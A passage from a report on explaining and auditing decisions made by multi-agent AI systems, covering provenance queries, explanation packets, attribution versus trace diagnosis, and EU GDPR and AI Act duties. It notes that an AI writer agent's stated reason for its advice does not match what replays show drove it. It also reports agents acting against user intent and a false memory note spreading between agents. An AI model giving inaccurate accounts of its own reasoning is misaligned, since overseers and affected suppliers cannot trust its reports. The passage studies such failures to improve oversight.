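- **Why not?** It returns the actions that the software blocked, with the policy and the reason.
- **What was the impact?** It returns later actions that used the same file.

A fourth query, for "what if", only marks actions that might be worth replaying.

Answers to "why not" questions are the most reliable. If the software blocks a command because a policy forbids network access, the rule in the record is the rule that blocked it. In the supplier case, the user could correctly learn from such an answer that the writer did not send the letter on its own because company policy required a manager's approval.

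The "why" query shows what happened before an action, which may not be what caused it, because the software links each action to the one immediately before it. For the supplier run, it would show that the analyst read three documents and then advised against renewal. The impact query has a similar limit, because a later action can open a file without depending on what changed in it.

So far, Aryan and Ekaputra have measured only speed. They tested one task, in which the agent had to repair a small Python project with failing tests. It succeeded in all 15 runs, with a median time of 4 to 5.5 seconds depending on the settings, and the median query took between 13 and 31 milliseconds. They plan to check the accuracy of the answers against labelled runs, and to remove parts of the system one at a time to see which ones the explanations need.

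### The minimal explanation packet

An explanation on its own gives readers no way to check it. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, therefore propose a "minimal explanation packet", which keeps the explanation together with its evidence and with signs of how reliable it is. For the supplier advice, a packet could contain:

- **Explanation:** M turned the analyst against renewal.
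- **Evidence and context:** the officer's request, the analyst's full input and output, the history of M and the delivery records.
- **Verification:** the replay counts, the result of the check on the log's hashes and a note that the writer's stated reason failed the test.

The company could give the auditor the whole packet and send the supplier a letter based on it. If the supplier disputes a sentence in the letter, the company can check the evidence behind that sentence.

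Chaduvula and colleagues also compared two ways of explaining results. Feature attribution scores each input by its influence on an output. For this they used LIME and SHAP, a common method based on Shapley values. Trace-based diagnosis searches the log of a run for the agent's mistakes.

Attribution worked well on the simple task of sorting job advertisements into IT and non-IT. When the researchers altered the inputs slightly, the ranking of the most influential words stayed similar, with a rank correlation of 0.86 for a simple statistical model and 0.61 for a small neural network (1 means identical rankings).

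For agents, they used 50 airline customer-service tasks and 33 tasks that required browsing the web. GPT-5 read the log of each run, without knowing whether the run had succeeded, and flagged six kinds of problem. The airline runs gave these results for three of them:

| Problem | Share of failed runs | Share of successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Losing track of the state of the task | 53% | 19% |
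| Acting against the user's intent | 63% | 42% |
| Calling a tool incorrectly | 32% | 45% |

Runs in which the agent lost track succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 74% for the others. The 49% reduction reported in the paper's abstract is relative; the absolute difference is 36 percentage points. Incorrect tool calls were more common in successful runs, perhaps because agents usually recovered from them. Only two of the web tasks succeeded, too few for a comparison.

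The airline percentages fit 31 successes and 19 failures, but the paper reports 28 and 22. With 31 and 19, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.03 for losing track, which is weak evidence because there were six kinds of problem to compare.

The researchers then trained a small model to predict success from the six flags and applied SHAP to that model. Acting against the user's intent had the highest average score (0.47), followed by losing track and incorrect tool calls (both 0.42). Such a ranking can help a company decide what to improve across all its runs, but an engineer cannot use it to find the faulty step in a single failed run.

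Chaduvula and colleagues conclude that attribution is unreliable for diagnosing agent failures and that logs are needed. Logs were bound to do better in their experiment, because the six flags contain no information about individual steps. No one checked GPT-5's flags against failures with known causes, either. The result is not evidence against the supplier replays, which applied Shapley values to the analyst's actual inputs and pointed to M.

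### Trust and judgement

None of these three groups tested their explanations on readers. Huynh and colleagues left it to later work to test whether applicants would accept theirs. Even if applicants did, that would not settle the main question, because people can accept a convincing explanation of a wrong decision. The finding on clinicians' trust in the randomised study of medical fact-checking does not settle it either.

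Aryan and Ekaputra have designed a study that could show whether generated explanations improve people's judgement or only increase their trust. Each participant would diagnose some runs from ordinary text logs and others from generated explanations, in varying order. The researchers would measure how quickly participants reach a diagnosis, whether it is correct, how much effort it takes and whether their confidence matches their accuracy.

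A company could run a similar test with its own staff by showing purchasing officers old recommendations, some known to be wrong, with and without explanations. If the explanations help, officers should reject more of the wrong recommendations and still accept the right ones. If they accept more of both kinds, the explanations have raised trust without improving judgement.

### The Dun & Bradstreet Austria ruling

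The law sometimes specifies what the affected person must receive. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when software alone makes a decision that significantly affects them. The Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) arose after an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month. Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company, had rated her automatically.

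Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had weighted certain data about her equally. But the score it disclosed suggested that her credit was very good, while the rating the operator relied on implied that she could not pay €10 a month. An expert appointed by a Vienna court wanted the company to disclose the data, the formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor and the ranges behind those values. The expert also wanted it to supply a list of scores calculated by the same rule over a year, so that she could check this information.

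The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held instead that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to meet this requirement. The complexity of the system is no excuse for giving no explanation. For a credit rating, it could be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. If the operator really had received a different rating from the one disclosed to the customer, Dun & Bradstreet would also have to explain the difference.

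The judgment requires an explanation that lets people understand which of their data the system used. The Court of Justice's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used", but the release is not binding.

The GDPR protects individuals, so a supplier that is a limited company could not rely on this right, although a sole trader might. Even then, the buying company could argue that its head of purchasing made the decision. That argument should succeed only if her review was more than a formality, and a log entry with her name and the time cannot show whether it was. Huynh and colleagues likewise did not know how to tell from provenance whether a human's involvement was meaningful.

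If the right did apply, sending the supplier the full trace would not satisfy it. The writer's sentence about the lawsuit would be concise and intelligible, but the replays suggest that it does not describe what the system did. The replay results come closest to what the court suggested because they show how different data would have changed the advice, but they do not show the principles by which the model weighed the note. The case concerned credit scoring, and it leaves open how much more a company must explain when the decision comes from a language model.

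### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires "high-risk" systems to record events automatically (Article 12). Providers and the organisations that use these systems must keep the logs they control for a suitable period, normally at least six months (Articles 19 and 26). Providers must also supply instructions that allow users to interpret the output (Article 13).

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation from an organisation that used an AI system to make a decision about them. The right covers decisions based on most of the high-risk systems in the Act's Annex III. It applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

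The EU has since postponed the high-risk requirements. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, respectively. The preamble to the amending regulation, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the high-risk requirements, so its date may not have moved with theirs.

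The transparency duties in Article 50, such as telling people they are interacting with an AI system, have applied since 2 August 2026, as COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* points out.

| Duty | Is a log enough? |
|---|---|
| Record events automatically (AI Act, Article 12) | Yes |
| Keep the logs (AI Act, Articles 19 and 26) | Yes |
| Tell people that they are interacting with an AI system (AI Act, Article 50) | No, it takes a notice, but no reasons |
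| Give people a copy of their personal data (GDPR, Article 15(3)) | Yes, if the company kept the texts |
| Explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision (AI Act, Article 86) | No, it takes reasons |
| Explain the procedure and principles actually applied (GDPR, Article 15(1)(h)) | No, it takes reasons |

Cuatrecasas does not list choosing suppliers among its fields, so the purchasing system would probably not count as high-risk. The same agents might well count as high-risk if the company used them to rank job applicants.

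Even for a high-risk system, six months of logs may be too little when agents have a memory. Suppose an agent writes a false note about an applicant in March and another agent uses it in November. The November log would contain the note, but the company might have deleted the March log that shows where it came from. Anyone who wants to explain decisions should keep the record of a note's origin for as long as agents can read the note, and for some time afterwards.

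### Trade secrets and other people's data

A full explanation of the supplier decision could expose protected information. The vendor that built the coordinator may regard the coordinator's instructions as a trade secret, and E names employees of another company.

In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Court of Justice ruled that a company cannot refuse a person access to information just because it believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data. The company must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that EU law does not allow such a blanket rule, because the authority or court has to weigh the interests in each case.

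Often the company can avoid the conflict by choosing what to disclose. In its letter, it tells the supplier that the false note came from a message about another company, without naming that company or its staff. That is enough for the supplier to understand the mistake, but an auditor who has to confirm it needs to read E itself. The coordinator's instructions matter to the supplier only if they affected the decision, for example if they required the coordinator to approve any advice that cites a lawsuit. The company could then describe that rule without sharing the rest of the instructions.

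The company should indicate where it has withheld information. Aryan and Ekaputra's software, for example, records which fields it has hidden and which set of rules it applied, without storing the hidden content in the trace.
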